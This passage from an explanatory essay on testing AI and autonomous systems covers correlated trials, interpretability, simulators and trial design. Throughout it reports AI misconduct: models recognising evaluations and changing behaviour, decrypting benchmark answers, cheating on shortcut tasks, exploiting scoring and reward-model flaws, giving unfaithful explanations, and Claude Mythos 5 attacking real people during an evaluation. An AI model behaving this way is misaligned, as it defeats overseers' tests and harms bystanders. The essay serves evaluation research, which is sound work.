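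The testers could instead assign the agent's source themselves. If the rates in the table still hold when they do, jamming lowers performance by 45 points for an agent restricted to radar and has no effect on one restricted to allied reports. Those results would show the testers how much performance depends on the reports. However, the results come from an agent that can't choose its sources, so the testers also need trials in which it can.

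Richard and colleagues recommend repeated trials, adversarial probes and statistical analysis across many runs. But repeating the trials would reveal the problem with old reports only if some runs included old reports.

On the open web, testers can't even list the sources. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers to such tests leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can find them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score that includes such runs partly measures whether the answers were online, which they won't be when a user asks a new question. Retrieved text can also act as an instruction to a language model, so Richard and colleagues warn that checking its format doesn't show it is safe for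 the agent to read.

### When one trial affects the next

An agent that keeps a memory carries something from each trial into the next. Suppose the results of any two trials have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over n trials is then

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single result. Take an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of 400 trials. If the trials are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 93 percent. With a correlation of only 0.01, it runs from about 83 to 97 percent, and the 400 trials are worth about 80 independent ones. More trials soon stop helping, because even a million would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or 100.

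Real correlations will be less regular than this, since recent trials probably matter more than old ones. But testers who ignore correlations will report too narrow an interval. Testers can't estimate a correlation shared by all trials from a single agent's results, but they can run several copies with separate memories and see how much the results differ between copies.

Memory can also shift the result itself. After a trial with jammed radar, an agent that has learned the radar is unreliable may avoid it in the next trial, even though the radar is now clear. Running the trials in random order spreads this carry-over across both conditions but doesn't remove it. The measured effect of jamming therefore applies to an agent that has recently encountered jammed and clear radar about equally often. An agent on a patrol where jamming is rare may behave differently.

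Wiping the memory before each trial solves both problems, but the results then describe an agent with no stored history. In the naval scenario, the agent is useful partly because its memory gives each new watch officer an up-to-date picture. It also passes on its own earlier inferences without distinguishing them from observations. Richard and colleagues point out that this can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

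A better compromise is to save several memories of different ages and start each trial from a fresh copy of one of them. Testers can then vary memory as a factor, although before deployment they have only artificial memories to use. Even fresh copies may not be independent if the agents share the open web, where Anthropic has reported new ways for one agent to contaminate another's run.

The steps within a run depend on one another too, because the output of each becomes the input to the next. Small early differences can grow, and Richard and colleagues expect a planning agent to produce different plans for two military staffs who give it the same problem. Testers should therefore count a run of 50 steps as one trial, not 50.

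### A factor with one level

Whether a situation looks like a test may itself be a causal factor. Code it as x_T, with +1 for situations that look like tests and −1 for those that look like ordinary use, and add it to a fitted response model:

y = b₀ + b_T x_T + other terms + error

If every trial looks like a test, x_T is always +1. The analysts can then estimate only the sum b₀ + b_T, while performance in ordinary use depends on b₀ − b_T. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 95 percent of trials. If b_T is 0, the rate in ordinary use is also 95 percent. But b₀ = 0.75 and b_T = 0.20 fit the trials just as well, and they imply a rate of 55 percent in ordinary use. As with the car at the kerbs, more trials of the same kind would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

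This matters only if a system can tell tests from ordinary use, and many can. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were evaluations. The highest AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for X-rays, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*.

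Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, using the questions that worked best for each model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model they compared rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, whoever the user was. The researchers also asked the models about testing directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice without a hint. The scores are also valid only if the models answered honestly.

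Even without a hint, recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. The model may have considered this without believing it. But testers could learn little by comparing those cases with the other 4 percent, because the scenarios that raised no suspicion probably differed in other ways.

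A model's internal activity may differ between test prompts and ordinary ones even when its responses don't mention testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public weights. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. Yet on prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would produce such a sign. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style.

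### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A system might recognise every test and still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The score met the threshold in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. A tester can't adjust the results to reflect real use from a count of affected transcripts,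 because the adjustment requires the direction and size of the change.

OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in production. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

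The researchers then changed what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test or a false one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agents had already recognised the test, telling them about it would have changed little, and the experiment would not show how they behave when nothing looks like a test. The second result suggests that "test or not" is too crude a factor. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence may continue despite a warning that it would respect if it thought the test measured caution.

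A small experiment on another company's models fits this reading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The line announces the test and also hints at its purpose, which may be why it worked when OpenAI's plain announcement did not. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from one environment and a few days' work.

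Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's whole benchmark of such traps, while the next most honest model cheated in about 30 percent. But it exploited unintended scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task, where a tester who had seen only the benchmark would have expected it to be more honest.

OpenAI's agents did worse in tests than in use, and Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about the benchmark. Testers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that systems always behave better in tests. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences.

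Even a model's own explanation may not show which of these happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

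XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. This is ordinary confounding, because both changed between model generations.

### Can testers vary the factor?

To estimate how much a model's behavior changes when a scenario looks like a test, testers also need scenarios that don't. They can make their scenarios more realistic, then use methods like those of Li and colleagues to check whether models can still tell them from real use. If a model can't tell the difference when asked, it probably won't notice it unprompted.

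Testers should aim for the same level of suspicion in testing as in real use, and don't need to remove it entirely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks make a model wonder whether it is being tested wherever they occur. If users bring the same tasks in the same proportions, that suspicion will also arise in real use, and the test still represents real use. Making tests realistic also carries risks, because an agent that can reach real people from the test environment can harm them, as the AISI incident showed.

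Records from real use directly supply the condition that tests lack, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production. But nobody assigns users' tasks at random, so they may differ from test tasks. Hsu and Arnesen compared decisions that depended on a similar distinction, but any remaining difference between the tasks could explain part of the gap. Serious failures may also be too rare to compare, and a new model has no records from real use.

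Developers can partly fill that last gap by taking a real conversation with an older model, deleting the end and having the new model continue it. Li and colleagues found that such conversations keep traces of the older model. Which older model had been used still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages. The new model is therefore continuing a conversation it might not have had itself.

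Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to control whether it notices that it is being tested. One technique, called steering, is to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates tests from ordinary use, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Heidari and colleagues made models mention testing more often by steering them towards the "test" side. Steering the other way did not reliably reduce the mentions, which were already close to zero, and strong steering sometimes made one model produce empty responses.

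*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama, inducing this awareness lowered the measured bias from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, while suppressing the awareness made almost no difference. Awareness of testing can therefore change the model's behaviour, but it probably didn't affect the original score, perhaps because the model was rarely aware. Only 0.8 percent of its unsteered responses contained words about testing.

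Steering may change more than the intended factor. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in *GPT-OSS-20b*, an open model from OpenAI, steering with features linked to sycophancy (the tendency to give people what they seem to want) raised awareness of testing about as much as steering with features linked to scheming. If a steered model behaves differently, testers still have to work out which they changed: sycophancy, scheming or awareness of testing.

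Outside testers also cannot steer some of the models for which they might most want to use steering. In the self-preservation study, Claude 4.5 Haiku showed awareness of testing in 42.6 percent of cases and a bias of only 12.7 percent. The low bias could be the model's normal behaviour or a response to the test. The researchers would have had to steer the model to tell which, and they could not because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

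## How can testers find out what drives a system's decisions?

Testers who know what drives a system's decisions can work out which differences between a test and real use matter. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to establish a decision model before they generalise from the system's performance. In their process, called OVVA, testers obtain a model, verify that it explains the system's behaviour, validate it under realistic conditions, and accredit it, which means officially accepting it for a particular use. The model has to predict behaviour well enough for its purpose, but it doesn't have to describe everything inside the system. A soldier deciding whether to switch the system on may need a simpler model than a tester who wants to interpolate between results.

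### Reading the design

If a system is symbolic and modular, testers can work out most of its decision model by examining the designers' choices. For example, if a patrol robot follows the rule "challenge anything warm, taller than one metre and within 50 metres of the fence", testers know before the first trial to vary temperature, height and distance. They can also predict some failures, such as missing a crawling intruder. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a car recognises the edge of the road by its painted lines, so testers can infer without a trial that it will fail on gravel.

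A rule that testers can read may still depend on a component they can't. If a neural network decides what counts as "warm", the tester knows what the network's output is used for but not how the network produces it. Purely symbolic systems also tend to perform worse than neural networks on specific tasks, so Porter and colleagues expect testers will rarely be able to rely on the design alone.

A monolithic neural network has no such rules, so testers have to infer its decision model from data. They feed it many inputs, record the outputs and work out which aspects of the inputs influence the decisions, an approach called model induction. This takes large amounts of realistic data. For a system that only classifies images, testers can use recordings from real missions, preferably made with the same kind of sensor. Recordings are less useful for a drone that flies around any object it can't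 identify, because they don't show the object from the other side.

### Changing one feature

Testers can check a suspected cause by giving the system two inputs that differ in one feature. If a vehicle stops at a red stop sign but drives past the same sign recoloured blue, the colour affected its decision. Testers can often return a system to the same state and run it again, which lets them measure a feature's effect on a single decision. A medical trial instead measures an average effect over a group, because a doctor can't give a patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment.

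Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was apparently relying on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic. An AI agent chose the edits, typically 5 to 15 for each behaviour, and each investigation cost about $1 to $2.

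These experiments work only if the edit changes nothing except the feature being tested. A tester who recolours a sign with image-editing software may also blur its outline. To measure the effect of the editing itself, she can use the same software to repaint the sign in its original red. Suppose the vehicle stops at 98 percent of untouched signs, 90 percent of repainted red ones and 30 percent of blue ones. If the editing lowers the stopping rate equally for both colours, it accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop and the colour for 60. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model screen out edits that changed several things at once. They also excluded unstable behaviours, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt.

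If an edit has no effect, the feature may still matter. Imagine a vehicle that stops for anything red or octagonal.

| | Octagon | Other shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stops | Stops |
| Blue | Stops | Drives on |

The tester starts with a red octagon and changes its colour, and the vehicle still stops. She restores the colour and changes the shape, and it stops again. She might conclude that neither feature matters, although the vehicle relies on both. She has to change both at once to discover this.

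*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises tests that vary one concept at a time, because they miss how concepts interact. The paper instead compares real cases that differ in one or two features, such as two patients in a medical dataset. This also avoids artificial inputs that the system would never receive, such as blue stop signs. But when two features differ, the comparison can't show which of them changed the answer.

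Testers also can't edit a cause until someone suspects it. The agent in the Gemma case both proposed and tested causes. Karvonen and colleagues think many of its written explanations are partly wrong or incomplete, so they count only the measured effects of the edits as evidence.

### Maps of what mattered

A saliency map can suggest what to edit. It marks each pixel of an image according to how strongly that pixel influences the network's output. The simplest version uses the gradient

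sᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

where f is the network's score for, say, "stop sign" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If sᵢ is large, a tiny change to that pixel would noticeably change the score. The map shows where in the image the network is sensitive but not which property it uses there. A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape could both produce maps that highlight the sign.

A more basic fault of some early maps was that they depended little on what the network's higher layers had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explains the network's decisions should then change. Maps made from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the researchers randomised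 the higher layers. Those maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which finds outlines in any picture without using any information about the network. People had found them convincing because they highlighted the outlines of the right objects.

A method that passes this check can still mislead, so testers should treat its maps as hypotheses to test. Researchers studying COVID-19 detectors did this by swapping the markers on X-rays.

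### Intervening inside the network

Testers with access to a network's weights can also alter its internal activity and see whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

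The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced one another on this prompt and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. One path in the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute and not Claude, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento.

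Claude therefore did use an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used the shortcut and the reasoning at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated, so a tester who stops looking after finding one cause risks missing others.

Testers can also intervene inside a model to test causes that aren't visible in the prompt. The same researchers examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. After writing a poem, the model often added an unrequested verse about the task. When the researchers suppressed features linked to the flaws, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

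Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they can't explain why it attended to one word rather than another.

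More recent results for image generators are similarly mixed. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the influences in its graphs with the effects of switching off one source at a time in the original model. The median rank correlation was 0.64 for one generator and 0.57 for another, where 1 means that the graph ranked the sources in the same order as the measured effects and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. Such a graph can help testers choose which components to examine, but they still have to measure the effects.

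A successful intervention shows that a component mattered for a particular input. To plan a field test, testers also need to know which real-world conditions activate that component. The researchers' labels are only a rough guide to this. For example, one of the Texas features responded to text about the state's law and government.

### Asking the system

Language models can explain their own answers, and reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether these accounts mention what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39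 percent.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to sycophancy. These rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

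A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Testers who can see only the final answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

An incomplete explanation can still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues measured this by showing a second model a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and asking it to predict the first model's answer to the similar question. They then repeated this with the first model's explanation included. If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

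(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they remove a third of the errors, a gain of 33 percent (0.1 / 0.3). For the 18 models in the study, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

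Researchers disagree about whether a model can explain or predict its own behavior better than other models can. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and each model did this no better than the other did after training on the same data. The studies used different tasks, so both results could be right. Either way, testers can't assume that a system can accurately explain its own decisions.

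*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that asking a model to explain itself can also make its answers less accurate. It warns against drawing conclusions from a single run, because the same input can produce a different answer and explanation the next time. Self-explanations are most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, GPT-5.2's stated principle implied that swapping the sexes would make no difference, but a single paired input showed that it did.

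### Testing modules in lengthening chains

The decision model is easier to obtain if developers divide the system into modules whose inputs and outputs have clear meanings, even if each module is a neural network. Testers can see from the design what information passes between modules, then check whether each module does its job. Because they know what inputs a module takes, they can test it with artificial ones that cover the whole range.

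Ordinary compositional verification tests each module separately and assumes that the whole system works if the parts do. Porter and colleagues think this assumption is unsafe for systems that make decisions, because their parts can interact in unexpected ways. They propose cascading compositional verification, in which testers then connect the modules in longer and longer chains, working forward from the first module and backward from the last.

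Take an invented car with three modules. The first draws outlines around pedestrians, the second estimates their distance from the outlines, and the third decides whether to brake. Testers try each module 400 times with artificial inputs and find success rates of 97, 96 and 99 percent. If the car succeeds only when all three modules do, and each works as well in the chain as it did alone, the overall success rate should be

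0.97 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92

Each of the three rates has some sampling error. Carrying these errors through the multiplication gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 90 to 95 percent.

The testers then connect the modules.

| Chain | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines and distance | 93% | 84% |
| Distance and braking | 95% | 95% |

With 400 trials of each chain, the gap of 9 percentage points in the top row is too large to be chance. The distance module works properly with the braking module, so the fault probably lies in how the distance module handles real outlines. Perhaps the artificial outlines were smooth and the real ones are ragged. Testing each module separately would have missed this fault, and testing the whole car would have shown poor performance but not its cause.

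The calculation becomes harder if later modules send information back to earlier ones. It also can't reveal a factor that the testers left out of every chain. If all the artificial pedestrians are standing, the results don't show what happens when one is in a wheelchair.

### The simulator's circle

Systems that choose what to look at and where to go have to be tested in an environment where they can act. Live trials are expensive and may be dangerous before testers understand the system, so testers usually start with a simulator. But every simulator leaves something out, so testers have to validate it by showing that it includes the factors that matter to the system. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22 for black-box systems, because testers hoped to use the simulator to find out what those factors are.

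Some developers try to include as much as possible in their simulations, using lasers to map an entire test range and reproduce it in detail. They don't have to choose which features of the range to include, but such simulations take great effort to build and may run slower than real time. They also represent only that range, so if every road on it has a kerb, every simulated road will too.

Philosophers have studied the same problem in biology. In *Across the Boundaries*, Daniel Steel (2008) discusses what he calls the extrapolator's circle. A researcher who wants to apply results from rats to humans has to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But if she could learn enough about humans to establish this, she might not need the rat studies.

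Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism at selected stages, particularly where the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison and concluded that rats were the better guide to its effects on humans. They didn't first have to measure how much cancer it causes in humans. Steel adds that comparing a late stage can be enough if any earlier difference that matters would show up there.

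Testers can check a simulator for a modular system by comparing what the system's perception modules output in the simulator and on a real road. If the later modules receive nothing else, and these outputs match, the later modules should behave the same way in both places. Testers then don't need to know in advance which details of the road matter. A monolithic network has no intermediate outputs to compare, so it is harder to validate a simulator without that knowledge for these networks, which are the systems that most need simulation.

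Porter and colleagues propose alternating between simulation and live trials. Testers use the simulator to explore many conditions and to justify a few low-risk live trials. They use the live results to correct both the simulator and the decision model, then move on to riskier conditions. This partly avoids the circularity, because a mismatch between the simulator and reality can reveal a missing factor that nobody had listed. If a car turns back at every simulated road edge but drives over a real one, testers will ask what was different about the real one.

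A mismatch can appear only if the missing factor varies in the live trials. Suppose 3 percent of the places where the car will operate have edges without a rise. If testers choose live sites at random from those places, the chance that they never meet such an edge is

(1 − 0.03)ⁿ

where n is the number of sites. This is 54 percent for 20 sites and 5 percent for 100. Running 100 trials at one site counts as one site, because its kerbs don't change. Alternating between simulation and live trials therefore works only as far as the live trials are varied, and military testers have few ranges.

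Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of evidence. Freeman, Wach and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, propose calculating the probability of each outcome in the field from the simulated outcomes:

P(field outcome i) = Σⱼ P(field outcome i | simulated outcome j) P(simulated outcome j)

Suppose a simulated system detects 95 percent of vehicles. In matched live trials, the real system detects 90 percent of the vehicles that the simulated one detected and 20 percent of those it missed. The predicted detection rate in the field is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 86.5 percent. But the rates of 90 and 20 percent come from the places where testers ran live trials, and may be wrong elsewhere. Porter and colleagues suggest estimating, separately for each set of conditions, the probability that the simulator matches reality closely enough. This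 would at least show testers where they have little live evidence.

### What access makes possible

Testers who can only send inputs and observe outputs can still use paired inputs. They need the developer's cooperation to do much more, and the programmes that Porter and colleagues dealt with refused to give it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the Defense Department may lack a company's training data and may itself hold mission data too sensitive to share with the company.

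Training data help testers decide what to suspect. In the invented set of 10,000 road images described earlier, 5,050 contained a particular red and 5,000 of those contained a stop sign. Anyone with the images could find that 99 percent of those containing the red also contained a sign, and plan a trial with a red awning. Without the data, a tester might never think to check colour, though the count wouldn't prove that the network uses it.

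Sparrow and colleagues want evidence of where a failure began, and logs of a system's internal outputs can give testers that evidence. Porter and colleagues want systems to have built-in recorders that also collect data during exercises and missions, where conditions vary more than on a test range. But a log of a monolithic network's internal activity may be as hard to interpret as the network itself.

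Testers with access to a model's weights can intervene on its internals. In 2025, Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). When a model's weights are secret, outside testers still depend on its developer to run such analyses or give them access.

Nobody has established how much testing such access saves. Freeman and colleagues hypothesise that testers need fewer samples if they have the model, fewer still if they also have its training data and algorithms, and even fewer if they have the design documents. Their project developed a framework for studying this and tried two pilot scenarios, one with football footage and one with vehicle tracking, but it did not measure the savings. If the savings can be measured, a buyer could weigh the price of data rights against the cost of the extra trials needed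 without them.

### Is interpretability too immature?

Some researchers doubt that testers can obtain a trustworthy decision model of a neural network. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) argued that only black-box testing could be applied to neural networks and that their behaviour could not be rigorously explained. The Dallas experiment shows that researchers can now do more than black-box testing, but it explained only one answer to one prompt, which is far from the rigorous model of behaviour that Sifakis had in mind.

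The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether three interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. Each tool translates a network's internal activity into words or labelled concepts. An AI agent read a conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit to the prompt would substantially change a particular behaviour. The researchers had already measured each edit's effect, so they could check the agent's estimates.

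None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for both main models studied and for agents from three companies, and it still held after another AI model had spent a night optimising how the agent used the tools. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom a claim that one caused the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal claim in only 0.6 percent of cases.

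The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a secret stands out because it appears in the network's activity but nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary error, such as a misleading parameter name, is already visible in the prompt, but the tester doesn't know that it caused the error. The agent in the experiment could only read the network's activity, so the result doesn't count against methods that alter the activity and observe what happens.

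Those methods have problems of their own. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "a very significant likelihood" that theirs would miss a computation important for safety, so a failure to find a problem is only modest evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system has a dangerous flaw, and her method finds such flaws 30 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to

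(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15

The sceptics are therefore right that current interpretability tools can't support an assurance case by themselves. But Porter and colleagues require a decision model that predicts the system's behaviour, wherever the idea for it came from, so testers don't have to trust the tool. Testers can check many such predictions with paired inputs, as Karvonen and colleagues did to obtain their correct answers.

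Paired inputs are least useful when testers can't change the suspected cause without changing something else. For example, no simple edit to a prompt can remove only a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Testers most need to read or alter the network's internal activity in these cases, but they have no independent way to check the results.

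## How should test points be chosen when the causal factors are in doubt?

Testers who doubt their decision model should choose trials that could prove it wrong. Standard test plans are instead designed to estimate the effects of known factors as precisely as possible. Porter and colleagues start from the principle that testers can falsify a decision model but never prove it. On this view, a trial has little value if it repeats conditions in which the system already works well, or if two plausible decision models predict the same result.

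### Learning from surprises

Before each trial, testers write down what the decision model predicts, preferably as a probability. A result with a very low predicted probability is then evidence against the model, even if the system performed well. Suppose the testers predict that the drone that may recognise trucks by their shadows will succeed 20 percent of the time under cloud, but it recognises nine trucks out of ten. If the prediction were right, the chance of nine or more successes would be about 4 in a million. Nine or more misses in ten would be equally unlikely if the predicted success rate were 80 percent.

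The testers then have to find out why the prediction failed. Porter and colleagues point out that a broken sensor or actuator is no real evidence against a decision model. The fault may also lie in only one part of the model. If a car brakes late, for example, the testers may be right about when it decides to brake but wrong about how it estimates distance.

Internal logs help testers diagnose the cause of a result. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends recording sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, though it acknowledges that few resources exist for such instrumentation. Even with a monolithic network, testers can check whether the camera was working. They should also check after expected results, because people tend to look for broken sensors only when they dislike the outcome.

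If the equipment worked, the testers revise the model, which may include the wrong information or be too simple. They then need to test the revised model in new trials, because they built it to fit the result that surprised them. Without new trials, they could explain away every failure with an exception ("it recognises trucks, except near bridges") and never learn to predict the next one.

### One trial at a flat edge

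The car that may detect rises in the ground instead of road edges shows how much the choice of trial matters. Sixty successes at edges with a rise gave the testers no reason to prefer model A (the car detects edges) to model B (it detects rises). At an edge without a rise, model A predicts that the car will turn back with probability 0.98, and model B with probability 0.02. If the car fails to turn back, the likelihood ratio is

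P(miss | B) / P(miss | A) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

A single miss therefore favours model B by 49 to 1. A tester who had thought A four times as probable as B should now give B a probability of about 92 percent. If the car turns back instead, the result favours A by 49 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 80 to 99.5 percent. The testers can use a flat boundary between asphalt and grass instead of a cliff.

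Sensor faults weaken the evidence from a miss. Suppose a sensor fails in 5 percent of trials and the car drives on regardless. The probability of a miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069 under model A and 0.981 under model B, so a miss favours B by 14 to 1. If the logs show that the sensors worked, the ratio returns to 49 to 1.

Two misses would favour B by 49², or 2,401 to 1, if nothing else linked them. If both trials were at the same site, wet grass or low sun could have caused both misses, so the second trial should be at a different site.

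### Designs for telling models apart

Statisticians have formal methods for finding informative trials like this one. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished research that aims to discover a mechanism from research that only estimates a process's output. Theory often suggests several mechanisms, each with its own mathematical model. Box and Hill proposed a sequential procedure for discriminating among these models, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment.

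Atkinson and Fedorov introduced another approach in 1975, called T-optimality, for choosing between two rival models. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, give its formula, which in slightly different notation is

T(ξ) = min_θ ∫ [η₀(x) − η₁(x, θ)]² dξ(x)

Here η₀(x) is the first model's prediction under condition x, and η₁(x, θ) is the rival's prediction, which depends on adjustable coefficients θ. The design ξ specifies what share of the trials to run under each condition. The formula measures the disagreement that remains after fitting the rival as closely as possible to the first model. The best design maximizes this disagreement.

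For example, the camera system detected 96 percent of vehicles at 1 km by day and 86 percent at 3 km. One model joins these rates with a straight line and predicts 91 percent at 2 km. Another, a quadratic curve that falls early and then levels off, predicts 87 percent. If the testers run trials only at 1 km and 3 km, a straight line can fit both rates exactly, so T is zero however many trials they run. With the curve as η₀ and the straight line as the rival, T is largest when half the trials are at 2 km and a quarter are at each end. Testers who wanted only to estimate the slope of a straight line would run every trial at 1 km or 3 km.

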